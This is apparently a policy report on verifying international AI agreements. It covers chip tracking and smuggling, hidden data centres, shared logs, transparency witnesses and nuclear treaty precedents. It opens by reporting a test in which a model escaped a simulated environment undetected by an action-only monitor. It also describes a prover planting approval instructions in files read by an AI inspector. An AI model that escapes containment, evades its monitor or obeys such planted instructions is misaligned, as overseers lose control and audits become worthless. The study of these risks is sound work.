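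In another test, UK AISI had models try to break out of a simulated closed environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions. The test suggests that monitors that see only actions can miss escapes, but it doesn't show how often the released model would escape, because UK AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

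Logs of real use contain private conversations and company secrets, which limits who can search them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests giving each reader a different view of the logs. An auditor might see permissions, software versions and any human overrides, while a person affected by an agent's action would see only the part that concerned them. This protects privacy, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model deceived its users would still need evidence from the conversations.

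### AI inspectors

An AI system could read the conversations and report only a conclusion. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, describes an AI inspector that runs inside a trusted execution environment and reads the prover's private files. The verifier asks it questions, and it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A session goes as follows:

1. The prover hashes every file and sends the signed list of hashes to the inspector, so that it can't change a file during the session.
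2. The verifier sends a question, such as whether a program does what its documentation says.
3. The inspector searches and reads the files, and both it and the prover add each exchange to a signed hash chain.
4. The verifier receives the one-word answer with an attestation. The full reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the prover can open.

An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a model's weights, but enough for a verifier to learn a few sensitive facts, such as whether the company is working on a certain product. Four such sessions could in principle reveal a 256-bit secret key, so the prover has to limit the number of sessions as well as the number of questions in each.

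Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When Rowstron gave the verifier the wrong paper, the system correctly concluded every time that the code didn't match. The system also answered three broader questions about each program, including whether the code was complete and whether its cryptography was correct. Those answers should not depend on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron swapped the papers.

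The prototype provides less privacy than the full design because Rowstron simulated the protected hardware and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro over the internet, which sent some of the data to Google's service. A smaller model could run entirely inside the protected hardware, but would probably be a worse inspector. The prover can hide instructions in its files telling the inspector to approve them. Rowstron's design can't prevent this and relies on the signed record to expose the trick later. The risk of exposure may deter a company that fears a lawsuit but is unlikely to deter a state.

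Another experiment shows that an AI inspector can miss simple problems. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 30 files of evidence about computer networks. In 24 of them, the researchers had planted a visible defect, such as an outdated measurement or a summary presented as raw data. Both models accepted all 30. A simple program with rules for the four types of planted defect rejected all 24 bad files and accepted the six good ones.

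More capable models would probably do better, but the comparison suggests that fixed rules should check hashes, dates and known defects, while the AI inspector should handle questions that nobody can reduce to a rule. A verifier should also test the inspector on files with planted problems, both before relying on it and afterwards. Even a reliable inspector can check only the files the prover supplies, so it would miss any conversations the prover left out.

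## How much computing could stay outside the record?

Besides omitting conversations, a prover can leave a whole data centre out of the record, and even perfect records of its declared sites would not reveal it. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes two separate parts of their work: checking the material at declared sites and making sure that a state has no secret sites.

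### Following the chips

The most direct way to find hidden computing would be a *chip registry*, a list of every AI chip with its owner and location, kept from the factory onwards. A verifier could then subtract:

missing chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips shown to be destroyed

Few companies design or make AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. Epoch AI uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many silicon wafers it sold, and compares chip sales with the supply of wafers, packaging and memory. But such estimates are too rough to show how much computing is outside the record. Most figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even a 5% error in a world stock of 20 million chips would be a million chips, so a registry would need the manufacturers' own records.

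Even when those records give the correct number of chips, they can be wrong about who has them. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) from TSMC, in violation of US export controls.

Smuggling into China is the best test of how well investigators can trace deliberately hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip may count as two or more.) Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of diverted chips, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

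The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how the subtraction can work. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that those GPUs went to China.

Customs data have revealed more about smuggling routes than about quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. In the largest US chip-smuggling indictment, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that smugglers also use simple tricks, such as labelling chips as tea or toys. It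 adds that the estimated profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded the annual enforcement budget of the US agency responsible for stopping such smuggling.

Location checks could show that a chip has moved after its sale. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. The method is precise enough to show that a chip has probably left a country, but not that it has moved to a secret building across town. If a chip stops answering, the verifier knows it is missing but not where it went.

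### Looking for the buildings

A large site would be hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. At the same ratios, a site with the computing power of 300,000 H100s would draw about 470 megawatts and cost $15 billion.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains how outsiders might notice such a site. Commercial satellites can make out objects less than a metre across, including specialised cooling units, and infrared cameras can detect the site's heat. Power use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does. But a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water or put the data centre inside a power plant. The precedents the paper cites for these methods come from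 other fields. For example, nuclear inspectors use satellite images to check what states tell them and to plan visits. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Public tracking of data centres is far from complete, even when owners aren't hiding them. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI was following more than 60 very large sites in July, some still under construction. Together they represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed AI computing.

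Investigators can also miss plans that are fairly easy to find. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports that Bloomberg spoke to people familiar with US smuggling investigations, and none had known about the Xinjiang projects. Nvidia replied that asking for restricted products on a web page is not the same as building and running a data centre. That is fair, since the documents show only what the developers intended to obtain. But a state that was breaking a treaty would presumably not publish its plans.

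Once a verifier suspects a particular building, inspectors can count the chips there if the state lets them in. They also need to make repeat visits, because a single check doesn't rule out diversion. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one broker's $120 million order because it was so large, yet Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted to China.

People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new hardware. Each could in principle uncover any kind of violation, including a hidden site, but it is unclear how well they would work. Wasil and colleagues describe an encouraging precedent from finance. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three of them exposed the misuse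 of up to $58 billion a day in customer funds at Merrill Lynch. Someone reporting a secret government data centre would face much greater danger, and the government might stop its staff from contacting the verifier. Wasil and colleagues suggest that verifiers regularly meet employees in person.

### Plan A's 98.5%

Plan A depends on the United States and China finding nearly all existing chips and moving them to monitored sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of these chips. They would start with the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and find the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both countries would also send auditors to the chip factories, so that new chips went only to licensed buyers.

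Verifiers would have to rely heavily on the customer records, because the 60 or so largest sites hold only about a quarter of the world's AI computing. Many of these records should be easy to get. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, and each could list its own chips. Records for China would be harder to get, because Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's computing.

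Nobody has tried to trace chips on this scale, so the 98.5% is a forecast, and it assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The AI Futures Project also estimates, with 80% confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. An untraced 1.5% would be close to the pessimistic end of that range. The group says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

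The smuggling figures are a reason to consider the pessimistic end of the range. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing exceeds the total in publicly alleged cases by about 360,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.8% of a world stock of 20 million. Two governments with access to Nvidia's files should find more of the smuggled chips than journalists and prosecutors have, but one of those governments may be buying them.

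### What the remainder could compute

The latest world total from Epoch AI is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. If 1.5% of the chips sold were hidden, they could perform the following in 100 days:

300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

That is slightly more than the largest known training run. Our World in Data lists an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but about half of the notable models in its database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate. The hidden chips would also match the world's largest data centre of June 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 H100-equivalents.

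The stock has grown a lot since then. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the stock would have reached about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation, but Liang's figures imply a similar total.

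It also matters what the 1.5% is a percentage of. Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5% both to all existing chips and to China's alone. About 10% of the world's AI computing has gone to China since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so the second reading gives a hidden project a tenth as many chips:

| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Time to match GPT-6 Astra's training |
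|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips, end of 2025 | 30,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | about 2.5 years |
| 1.5% of the world's chips, end of 2025 | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 91 days |
| 1.5% of the world's chips, September 2026 (extrapolated) | 630,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 43 days |

All three rows assume the chips work together as one efficient cluster. They leave out unexplained hours on declared machines, which a cheater could also use.

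### Why fewer chips may be enough later

Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If a model takes C operations to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, an equally able model will take C/gᵗ operations after t years. The 30,000 chips in the first row can do about a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's training in 100 days. If the requirement fell threefold each year, the same chips could train an equally able model in 100 days after about two years, or after less than one year if it fell tenfold each year.

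Nobody knows what g will be. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. This figure concerns inference and reflects cheaper hardware and lower prices, so it doesn't measure g. But it suggests that an amount of hidden computing that looks harmless when an agreement is signed may not stay harmless for long. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements between distrustful states become impossible once university-scale hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide that much hardware.

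Plan A proposes restricting research on algorithms while letting monitored computing grow, because new ideas can leak to a hidden project but chips can't. But the hidden project could still do its own research, and it might not need many chips if Barnett is right that limits on computing do little to slow such research.

A cheater could also divide its chips among many small sites. If it put 300,000 H100-equivalents in 100 buildings, each would draw about five megawatts, which is much easier to disguise than 470. For now, dispersal is a poor way to train a frontier model because training across so many sites is difficult, though better compression of the data sent between them would help. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, using dedicated AI chips.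 The same essay reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Some dangerous uses of AI require no secret training. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A search for large data centres would not find someone doing this with a few rented chips.

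At the earlier figure of 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, a large hidden site with 300,000 accelerators could run six million copies of such a model at 100 tokens a second each. Newer chips may be better at running models than their H100-equivalent ratings would imply. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

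### What a hidden project would still need

To run a frontier project, a cheater needs power, training data, spare parts and skilled engineers as well as chips, all without attracting attention. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In one version of its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the rest of the world has around 200 million.

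The staff may be the hardest thing to keep secret. If each of 1,000 people had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would expose it is over 99%. With 100 people, it is 39%. A state can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and AI agents could replace some of the staff.

A verifier can deter a state from starting a hidden project, even if hiding is possible, as long as the state expects to be caught before the project succeeds or expects the project to be too small to be worth the trouble. Suppose all the methods together have a 20% chance of finding the project each year. They would then have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years, which should deter most governments. But if better algorithms let the project succeed in two years, the chance of finding it in time would be only 36%. To get back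 to 89%, the verifier would need a 67% chance each year.

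## Is a neutral shared record necessary?

Evidence about AI development is spread among many parties. Nvidia knows which chips it sold, customs officers know which ones crossed a border, an auditor knows what a company's log contained, and a rival government may know none of this. A *neutral shared record* would give them all the same account of events without letting any of them control it. Whether they need one depends largely on what they would share.

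### What the parties could share

| Shared item | Example | What readers can check for themselves | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | Training logs, prompts, power readings | Whatever the evidence shows | Possibly methods, weights and private conversations |
| Commitments | The daily root of a company's log | That a record produced later already existed that day | Little beyond the timing and number of records |
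| Verdicts | "No run above 10²⁶ FLOP in March" | Who signed the verdict | The conclusion |
| Chip registry | Serial number, owner and site of each chip | Whether the chips made match the chips accounted for | How much computing each party has, and where |
| Common format | Agreed fields for describing a job | Nothing yet, but later records are easier to compare | Nothing |

Baker and colleagues count any access to information beyond what is needed to check compliance as a leak, even if the information never becomes public. By that standard, a store of raw evidence that every party could read would leak by design, because most parties would not need most of the evidence.

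A common format is the least controversial item. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to publish one format for job records and another for signed, hash-chained receipts, and to test them on a demonstration system with 16 H100s. Auditors in different countries could then use the same software without pooling data.

### One view for everyone

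A company has to check that its rivals have slowed down, and it has to know that they can see it has done the same, because a rival that doubts this may start racing again.

Suppose six companies have paused, and an auditor sends each one a private notice that the others are complying. Each notice has a 95% chance of arriving on time, and a company that hears nothing resumes training. A company that has received its notice can be only 77% sure that the other five have received theirs (0.95⁵). If it needs to be 80% sure of this to stay paused, it will resume even though everyone has complied. The auditor can avoid this problem by posting one notice in a place that all six are known to watch.

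Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Verifiable Compute Commons' *Founding Architecture & Governance Charter* proposes an institution to produce common knowledge, with the aim of "everyone knowing that everyone knows that everyone is in compliance".

The charter has little standing. It is an unsigned working draft, version 0.1. Verifiable Compute Commons' *Make a coordinated AI slowdown credible* presents the project as the flagship proposal of *The Acceleration Paradox*, a book whose author signs only as "AK". According to Verifiable Compute Commons' *Frequently asked questions*, some of the network's code exists, but the network isn't running yet. The places on the website for three participants' compliance signals are all empty.

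The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the argument more cautiously, suggesting that an internationally accepted way to verify developers' claims could help build "a common, trusted source of information" about what AI can do and where it is heading.

### Opening everyone's evidence at once

The charter's most original idea is an escrow that deals with the fear of being the first to open one's books:

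1. Each participant regularly encrypts detailed evidence of its compliance and deposits it in the escrow.
2. It also publishes a "heartbeat", a proof that it is within the agreed limits.
3. Nobody can read the deposits in normal times. One way to ensure this is threshold cryptography, which divides the decryption key among several holders so that only a set number of them together can use it.
4. If an agreed trigger occurs, everyone's evidence becomes readable to all participants at the same moment.

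The escrow improves on a simple exchange, in which both sides commit to their evidence and then reveal it. In a simple exchange, whoever reveals second can read the other side's evidence and then refuse to reveal their own. With the escrow, a participant can't hold back evidence it has already deposited.

However, the key holders become very powerful. If there are nine of them and any six can open the escrow, six can conspire to open it early and four can keep it shut. They also have to judge whether the trigger has occurred, since no program can reliably determine whether a government has broken an agreement.

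Choosing what to deposit is also difficult. If the escrow holds the encrypted files, anyone who steals enough parts of the key gets every participant's secrets. If it holds only the keys and the files stay with their owners, a guilty participant can delete its files before the trigger. The volume of data favours the second option, since one large cluster's yearly output could reach the 1,260 petabytes estimated earlier.

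Participants can also deposit false evidence. According to the charter, a participant that did this would have to falsify evidence continuously while others compared its claims with chip registries and power use. That comparison would make cheating harder, but the parties could do it without an escrow.

Common knowledge is a good reason to share verdicts, but a much weaker reason to share the evidence behind them. The six companies in the example all need to see the same notice, but they don't need to read each other's logs. They also need to trust whoever wrote the notice, which is the hardest part for rival states.

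### Two matching copies

Cankaya's design needs no trusted keeper, because the prover and verifier each store the same network-tap fingerprints. The design bans taking confidential data off the site, even encrypted, so it is incompatible with an escrow that stores encrypted evidence elsewhere. The ban seems wise for rival states, because a spy who copies an encrypted file today may be able to decrypt it years later.

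The design also creates common knowledge between the two sides, because each knows that the splitter has sent the other the same verdict.

Separate copies held by the prover and the verifier are enough as long as they agree. If the copies show different roots for March 3, each side can accuse the other of changing its copy, and an outsider can't tell who is right. The two sides can prevent this by signing each other's root every day. A side that later produces a root signed by the other can prove its case to anyone, and no third party has to store anything.

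Cankaya gives third parties some role. One rule in an illustrative agreement would require developers to send commitments to their model checkpoints to at least one independent governing body. But the checking needs only two sides, as does the reciprocal US-China audit proposed in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*.

### A ledger that nobody owns

Other countries and the public may distrust both superpowers, and two private copies do not help them. Some researchers would instead use a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so that no single operator can rewrite it.

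*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) explains why the obvious candidates for a neutral certifier fail over years. A person can leave or come under pressure. A single blockchain can halt, censor entries or split in two. A single running service can be seized or hacked. Kroehl proposes publishing the data and the rule for judging it, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same verdict.

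The protocol's purpose is to let members of a group check that whoever controls admission follows the group's published rules. Its signal counts only if five conditions hold together:

- a waiting period has passed without a valid veto;
- enough genuine participants have joined;
- they belong to enough independent groups;
- no participant has too much voting weight;
- no group has too large a share.

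The targets include 101 participants in at least four groups, with no participant holding more than 10% of the voting weight. In June, the registry behind the protocol held only dozens of agents, and one organisation ran it.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone who puts down a deposit become an auditor. The researchers argue that a central auditor is a single point of failure, works out of public view and can't keep up with the volume of AI output. In their system, programs check simple steps in a model's written reasoning, language models check ordinary ones and people check the hardest. The auditors vote and can lose their deposits for bad votes, and a blockchain records the decisions. The researchers calculate that the system tolerates 30% dishonest participants, and report 72.4% accuracy in tests.

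Neither system measures computing, and both would be hard to adapt to do so. If a company records two million GPU-hours of secret training as customer inference, everyone who adds up the ledger will get the same wrong total. Kroehl says that public recalculation solves the *oracle problem*, the difficulty of relying on whoever measures the facts, but it does so only for facts already in the published data. For computing, somebody still has to install the power meter or network tap that produces the data.

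Open participation is also a poor fit for state secrets, because a foreign intelligence service can put down a deposit as easily as an honest auditor can. Huang and colleagues divide the material into segments to make it hard to reconstruct, but a single segment could still describe a valuable training method. An accuracy of 72.4% is too low to justify accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

An open ledger would work better for publishing commitments and signed verdicts. Zhou treats a ledger run by one operator, a ledger run by several, a transparency log and a blockchain as interchangeable ways to keep the same records. The choice affects whom readers have to trust and, above all, whether they can be sure they are all seeing the same records.

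### When the keeper shows different histories

Suppose a neutral organisation keeps a log of AI training runs and shows Washington a version that includes a large Chinese run, but shows Beijing a version without it. Both versions can have valid signatures, unbroken hash chains and correct Merkle proofs. Each government can confirm that nothing has disappeared from the version it saw yesterday, but neither learns that the other was shown a different one. Computer scientists call this a *split view* or *equivocation*.

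The best-studied defence comes from *Certificate Transparency*, which protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate stating which cryptographic key belongs to that bank. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates, and a fraudulent one lets an attacker impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency makes the certificates public:

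1. An authority sends each new certificate to a public log.
2. The log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, typically within 24 hours.
3. The major browsers reject certificates that don't come with promises from at least two logs.
4. Monitors read the logs and alert website owners to certificates they didn't order.

*RFC 9162*, the IETF specification for the newer version of Certificate Transparency, explains that the logs let the people affected detect wrongly issued certificates but don't prevent them from being issued. In practice, the logs have exposed fraudulent certificates from Symantec, then a major certificate authority.

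The logs' operators can cheat too. A draft of the same specification, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), warns that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because it could show them inconsistent views. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, used automated proofs to test which additions would remove the need for this trust:

| Version | What it adds | Can it identify a dishonest authority if the logs are dishonest too? |
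|---|---|---|
| Basic system | Nothing | No |
| Gossip | Users send the roots they have seen to a monitor | No, but it can expose a log that shows different histories |
| Auditing | Users send the monitor the certificates they have received | Yes, for those certificates |

Gossip can show that a log's operator hid something, but not what it hid, because the parties compare only roots. Parties that did the same with an AI log could prove that the keeper had cheated, but they would still need the missing record to find out whether a developer had broken the rules.

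Chrome does limited auditing by having users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates they encounter. If each use of a fraudulent certificate had a 1% chance of being checked, an attack on 100 users would have a 63% chance of exposure, but a targeted attack on one user would have only a 1% chance.

Even with auditing, the monitor needs information about which certificates are genuine. Website owners can provide this because they know which certificates they ordered. Few outside readers of AI developers' logs have comparable knowledge, so a false entry could stay public for years without anyone recognising it.

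There are useful exceptions. A customer knows roughly how much computing it bought, so it could spot three million GPU-hours of disguised training listed under its name. A cloud company could likewise notice if a registry listed chips it had never received. These checks would work better against a company than against a state, which could order its domestic firms to confirm whatever the record contained.

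### Witnesses and several keepers

Readers can discover a split view only by communicating through a channel the keeper doesn't control. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) observes that existing designs use a public bulletin board, a blockchain or direct contact between auditors. It proposes using the contact lists in a messaging app, so that friends in effect check each other's view of the log. Either everyone gets the same view or somebody gets proof that the server cheated. The design assumes that everyone is always online, and users still have to contact a friend outside the app whenever they replace their keys.

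A few readers can easily compare roots directly, since two states form only one pair and six companies form 15. But the 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so a large group needs a better method.

*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) proposes independent *witnesses*. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old one. Readers accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. This can prevent readers from accepting a split view, whereas comparing roots afterwards only detects it.

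The number of witnesses needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are N witnesses, of whom up to f are dishonest, and readers require q signatures. Any two groups of q witnesses have at least 2q − N members in common. If this overlap is larger than f, it includes an honest witness, who would not sign two conflicting roots. The keeper therefore can't get both accepted if

2q − N > f

The log should also keep working if the dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, so q can be at most N − f. Substituting N − f for q gives N > 3f. Tolerating one dishonest witness takes four witnesses and three signatures, and tolerating three takes ten witnesses and seven signatures. The same arithmetic applies to ledgers that several operators run together. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) gives an example with more than 3,000 witnesses, where up to 1,000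 could conspire and still be unable to show two histories.

Two rival states can't meet both requirements, but they can meet the first by requiring both signatures on each root. One dishonest state then can't get conflicting roots accepted, although it can stop the record by refusing to sign. That may be acceptable under a treaty, because refusing to sign would itself be grounds for suspicion.

All readers need to rely on the same list of witnesses, or at least on lists that overlap enough. If American readers accepted only American witnesses and Chinese readers only Chinese ones, the keeper could give each group a different history, each with a full set of signatures.

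Adding operators doesn't automatically make a record safer. Browsers trust seven or eight log operators and require signed promises from two of them. With eight operators, an attacker has 28 pairs to choose from and can pick the two most willing to cooperate. Each added operator gives the attacker more options, unless the number of required promises rises too. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) points out that a second log adds little protection if the same group runs both.

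The technology is in use but still developing. Valsorda writes that newer transparency logs protect better against split views than Certificate Transparency does, and that their users check proof that an entry is in the log instead of relying on a promise. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes efforts to make witnesses widely available. IPng's *Certificate Transparency*, a page from a network operator, reports that a staging witness was tested with 50,000 logs and that the operator's production witness was still under construction in mid-2026.

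Witnesses check that a log only grows, not whether its entries are correct, so no number of witness signatures on the log's root would correct a false entry. Honest operators also make mistakes. In September 2025, IPng had to retire one of its logs because a software bug had put incorrect data into it.

### How arms-control treaties share data

Nuclear treaties have handled these choices in three quite different ways.

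The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The stations send their readings to the International Data Centre in Vienna, and the treaty entitles every member to all the data, raw and processed. The centre analyses the readings, but the treaty's members make the final judgement about whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty isn't in force, but the centre already operates, and a country with no stations of its own can examine the same readings as a superpower.

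New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had no central record keeper. The two sides exchanged full data on their missiles, bombers and launchers every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Inspections resembled a commitment followed by a random challenge. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried before the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

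Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the data exchanges broke down three years before the treaty expired in February 2026. Each side still had the data from earlier exchanges. A neutral keeper could have preserved the same data for others, but it couldn't have made either side send more.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects reports centrally and keeps them confidential. Its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons (INFCIRC/153) requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and restricts what it may pass to other governments. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the documents on the state's premises without the agency taking a copy. Other governments mostly receive the agency's conclusions. They have to trust it more than members of the test-ban system have to trust the data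 centre, but they also learn less about each other's industries.

The sensitivity of the evidence explains much of the difference. Seismic readings reveal little about the country that hosts the sensor, whereas an enrichment plant's design could help another country build one. AI verification involves evidence of both kinds. Satellite images and total chip sales could go to everyone, as seismic readings do. The number of chips at each site resembles New START's data on launchers. Training logs and customers' prompts are closer to plant designs, so they should stay on the prover's premises.

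### What a shared record costs

Gathering secrets in one place creates a target for spies. Sharing only commitments mostly avoids this, although a sudden jump in the number of entries could still reveal that a company had started a large project. Publishing a fixed number of entries each day, including dummies when needed, would hide such changes.

A party that gains control of the record's keeper can't forge another party's signature, but it can delay entries, refuse them or leak confidential ones. To limit the damage, the Verifiable Compute Commons charter makes its rules easy to tighten but requires a supermajority to weaken them. That protects against a government trying to weaken the rules, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct, such as a disclosure rule that turns out to expose trade secrets.

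Reporting delays matter more for AI than for most nuclear materials. Under INFCIRC/153, a state has until 30 days after the end of the month to report a change in its stock of nuclear material, so the IAEA might not learn of a March 1 change until April 30. In those 60 days, 100,000 accelerators could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for two training runs of the size that California's law covers. Within Certificate Transparency's 24-hour limit, they could perform only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is tolerable for accounting purposes. Neither deadline is short enough to stop someone from copying a finished model.

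Setting up a shared record also takes time, especially if many governments have to agree on who keeps it. The charter proposes starting with uses that companies already want, such as proving where a model came from or showing compliance with export controls. Harack (2025) argues more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification early improves the prospects for later agreements by reducing their costs and security risks. Common formats and public logs of commitments are good places to start because they are useful even if no treaty follows.

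### Three cases

A shared record is necessary when many parties have to act on the same facts and can't practically compare their copies, or when what they are tracking passes from one party to another. It is useful when the parties may later have to convince an outsider. It is unnecessary when only one party will read the evidence.

| Case | Evidence of workloads | Commitments | Verdicts | Chip records |
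|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator and one company | The regulator examines it, on site if necessary | The regulator keeps a copy | The regulator issues them | Ownership records and invoices |
| Two rival states | Stays at the prover's site | Each keeps a copy with the other's signature | Both receive them at once | A registry that both can check |
| Many states and the public | Stays at the prover's site | A public log with common witnesses | Published with signatures | A shared registry, with totals made public |

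With one regulator and one company, the company sends the regulator its latest root every day. At 32 bytes each, a year's roots take up about 12 kilobytes. The regulator is the only reader, so a split view isn't possible, and it can use its legal powers to demand the underlying records. A neutral keeper would add expense and another organisation to protect.

A second regulator changes this a little. A company could give the EU's AI Office one history and California another, but the two regulators could discover this by comparing roots. Publishing the roots would be more useful if people doubted the regulator itself. After an accident, for example, the published roots would help show whether the regulator had released the same records the company committed to beforehand.

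For two rival states, matching copies of workload records, signed by both, are better than a central record. They give each side proof against the other, don't require a keeper that both trust, and expose fewer secrets. The states might still deposit the signed roots with a third country, in case they later want to prove a violation to their allies.

Chips are different because both states buy them through companies in other countries. Suppose manufacturers have made a million chips, and the American and Chinese lists contain 500,000 each. If 50,000 serial numbers appear on both lists, the lists cover only 950,000 chips, and 50,000 are missing even though the two counts add up to a million. Neither state could discover this from its own list and the total. They need a common registry, or at least a way to match the serial numbers on the two lists against each other and against the manufacturers'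 records. The registry could hide the owners and sites until a mismatch appeared.

A shared record of commitments and verdicts is necessary when many states and the public need to check the results. Most governments have no inspectors in American or Chinese data centres, and they can't compare thousands of pairs of copies. A public log with witnesses from several blocs would let Brazil, Kenya and a newspaper confirm that they had received the same verdicts as Washington and Beijing, and that nobody had secretly replaced one. It would also give the companies and governments under the agreement the common knowledge that the charter is meant to create.

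A neutral shared record would not let most countries judge the verdicts for themselves. Members of the test-ban treaty can do so because seismic readings are safe to share, but the decisive evidence about a training run usually isn't. Most countries would therefore have to rely on whoever had examined the evidence, as the IAEA's members do.

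## Who would hold the evidence and settle disputes?

Countries that rely on others to examine the evidence need to know who will examine it, how they will reach a conclusion, and who will act if a state has cheated. Proposals published since 2025 would give the job to machines that both sides have inspected, to a council of the two strongest states, or to a body that includes countries with no frontier AI of their own.

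### Machines that both sides have inspected

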